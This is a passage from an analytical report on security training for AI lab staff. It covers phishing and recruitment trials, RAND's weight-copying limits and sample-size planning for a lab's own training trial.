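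California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company, but it doesn't require them to train staff in security. It also requires them to notify employees who work on safety risks of their legal right to report dangers. In a post about its compliance with SB 53, Anthropic argues that the law should explicitly forbid labs from lying about following their own frameworks. Such a rule would show whether a lab had run the training it promised, but not whether the training had worked.

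### How much depends on each kind of training

The plans use training for six purposes, and both the evidence and the fallback differ between them.

| Purpose | Evidence that training helps | Protection if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding phishing | Small benefit, no clear effect or slight harm in the largest trials; a bigger benefit at the Dutch ministry | Security keys for stolen passwords; filters and well-maintained computers for malicious files |
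| Reporting messages | No clear gain in the fintech trial; a large gain in MITRE's 72-person trial | Filters and login alerts, in part |
| Resisting recruitment | The same MITRE trial, with too few replies to show a difference | Copying limits for weights, but little for ideas |
| Noticing colleagues | Interviews and case histories, but no trial | Log reviews and two-person approval |
| Handling weights and settings | No trial | Software that prevents copying, and automatic checks |
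| Deterring insiders by telling them about monitoring | One hospital trial, with a large effect on casual rule-breaking | The monitoring itself |

Model weights have the most complete fallback if training fails. At SL3, RAND wants even authorised staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. In one of its examples, each approved researcher can take 1 GB of output a month from a secure server, and no more than 50 accounts have this allowance. One person would need 83 years to copy a 1 TB model. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part could be a tenth of that size or less. At a tenth, one researcher would need just over eight years, and all 50 together would need two months. Training might stop someone from trying, but the limit restricts careless, deceived and dishonest staff alike.

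Training employees to notice worrying behaviour in colleagues is harder to replace with software, which can't see everything that people do. RAND supports this training with a US Defense Department finding that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. That is a rough ceiling on the benefit, because in the other cases nobody is known to have noticed anything to report. The figure also leaves out honest employees who behaved in the same way, and it doesn't show how often people noticed early enough to prevent the theft.

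In MITRE's trial, the warning signs of recruitment included links to hostile countries. RAND points out that a spy can hide these and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. This gap in the advice matters especially at AI labs, where someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down, and someone who thinks the lab is too secretive might help a supposed campaigner for openness. Lessons should therefore concentrate on what the stranger asks for, such as internal documents or details of a training method.

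### Do the workplace trials apply to lab staff?

The largest randomised trials took place at a Californian healthcare provider, a Swiss company with many shop and transport workers, and a US fintech firm. Lain and colleagues, who ran the Swiss trial, doubted that their results would apply to specialised IT firms. An AI lab with a few thousand engineers and researchers differs from the Swiss company at least as much as those firms do.

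Technical staff may be harder to fool. In the text-message attack on Cloudflare, three of at least 76 employees (about 4%) gave away their passwords, compared with 22% of the untrained group at the Dutch ministry. The two groups received different messages, and with so few people the true Cloudflare rate could be from 1% to 11%. But if lab staff start from a lower rate, training can reduce it by less. A 12% relative fall, as at UC San Diego Health, would take a 4% rate down by about half a point. If an attacker wrote to 20 such people, the chance that at least one gave away a password would fall from about 56% to 51%.

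States are also more dangerous than the senders in the trials. They can study a lab for months, write from a real colleague's account and keep trying. At UC San Diego Health, training made little difference to how often staff fell for the most tempting lures, and a patient state would use lures at least as good as those. This is a reason to expect training to help less at a lab than it did in the trials.

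Lab staff might, however, pay more attention. A researcher who knows that intelligence services want the team's work has more reason to finish a lesson than a nurse who gets one between patients. A lab can also give hours of individual practice to the people who can reach its most valuable files. RAND's limits for SL3 allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, and at most 20 to make copies. No large trial has tested live coaching on such a small, well-informed group, so it could still work there despite the poor results for training web pages.

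MITRE's trial comes closest to a lab's situation, because its participants worked for a research organisation and the messages imitated recruiters. But AI researchers get many genuine offers. Suppose each of 2,000 employees gets one genuine message from a stranger each month. At the rates in MITRE's trial, they would report about 170 of these messages if they had only read the slides, and about 360 if they had also practised. The higher figure is about 17 false alarms per working day, which the security team could probably handle, but only if it planned for them.

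The findings about how people behave probably apply to AI labs better than the exact percentages do, because they don't depend much on the industry. Whether people click on a phishing email depends more on the lure than on their training, few people read a training page they can close, and an attacker who writes to many people needs only one of them to make a mistake. A lab would have to measure how much a particular course helps its own staff.

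### How a lab could test its own programme

A lab can't easily leave half its staff untrained, but it can still run a trial by keeping its current course for everyone and giving a new programme, such as monthly practice in reporting, to a random half of its teams. The other teams get it a year later. Assigning whole teams, as in the Dutch ministry's trial, makes the lessons less likely to reach the control group. It probably reduces precision only slightly, since click rates at the Israeli financial institution's branches varied about as much as chance would predict.

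Both halves should receive the same fake messages at the same time. People who didn't design the course should write them, so that the lab tests more than whether staff recognise the vendor's style. The tests should also include phone calls and approaches from supposed recruiters, and the stories should change every month.

Clicks are a difficult measure for an organisation of this size. Suppose the new programme lowers the click rate from 13.8% to 12.1%, roughly the gap at UC San Diego Health. With one message each, a trial would need about 6,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this. Sending more messages helps, but each new message to the same person adds less information, because some people are more prone to clicking than others:

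people per group = 6,100 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *m*

Here *m* is the number of messages and *r* is the correlation between one person's responses to different messages. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* gives a rough value for *r*. At that university, people clicked 20% of the time if they had clicked on the previous email and 9% if they had not, a gap of 0.11.

| Messages per person | People needed in each group |
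|---|---|
| 1 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 2,000 |
| 12 | 1,100 |
| 24 | 900 |
| Any number | At least 700 |

A lab with 2,500 staff would therefore have barely enough people for a trial that sends each of them one message a month for a year. But if its staff click on only 4% of messages, detecting a fall to 3.5% would take about 4,200 people per group, even with 12 messages each. If the lab's trial found no effect in that case, it would have learned very little and shouldn't report that training doesn't work.

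Several labs could pool their results. If five labs of 2,500 people each ran the same trial and sent each person 12 messages, they could detect a fall of about 0.7 percentage points from a rate of 13.8%. The SL5 Task Force already brings together security staff from competing labs, so it could agree on the messages and the measures. Each lab would need to share only its totals.

Reporting is a more practical measure for a single lab, because training may change it more. Detecting an effect as large as the one in MITRE's trial, from 31% to 55%, would take about 65 people per group, with one message each. Detecting an effect a third as large would take about 550 per group. The lab should also count how many genuine messages staff report and record how long the first report of each fake one takes. It can measure how many people call back before carrying out an unusual request. Following both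 groups for at least six months after the practice ends would show whether the gain lasts, provided that the control teams don't start their own practice before then.

To keep staff from hiding mistakes and skewing the trial, the researchers should see individual results and managers should see only totals. The lab should also decide in advance what result would make it drop the programme. A spy might pose as a regulator or a fellow critic of the lab, but if the lab's own security team did this as a test, employees could become afraid to talk to real regulators and critics. The lab can discuss this tactic in a lesson instead.

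A different exercise tests what happens when training fails. RAND recommends that labs at SL3 give outside testers an employee's login and see how far they get. The lab can pick ordinary accounts at random, as though their owners had fallen for a phishing message, and record whether the testers reach the weights or unpublished research and how soon anyone notices. The exercise needs no control group, and it shows the lab which accounts an attacker could use to do the most damage after one mistake.
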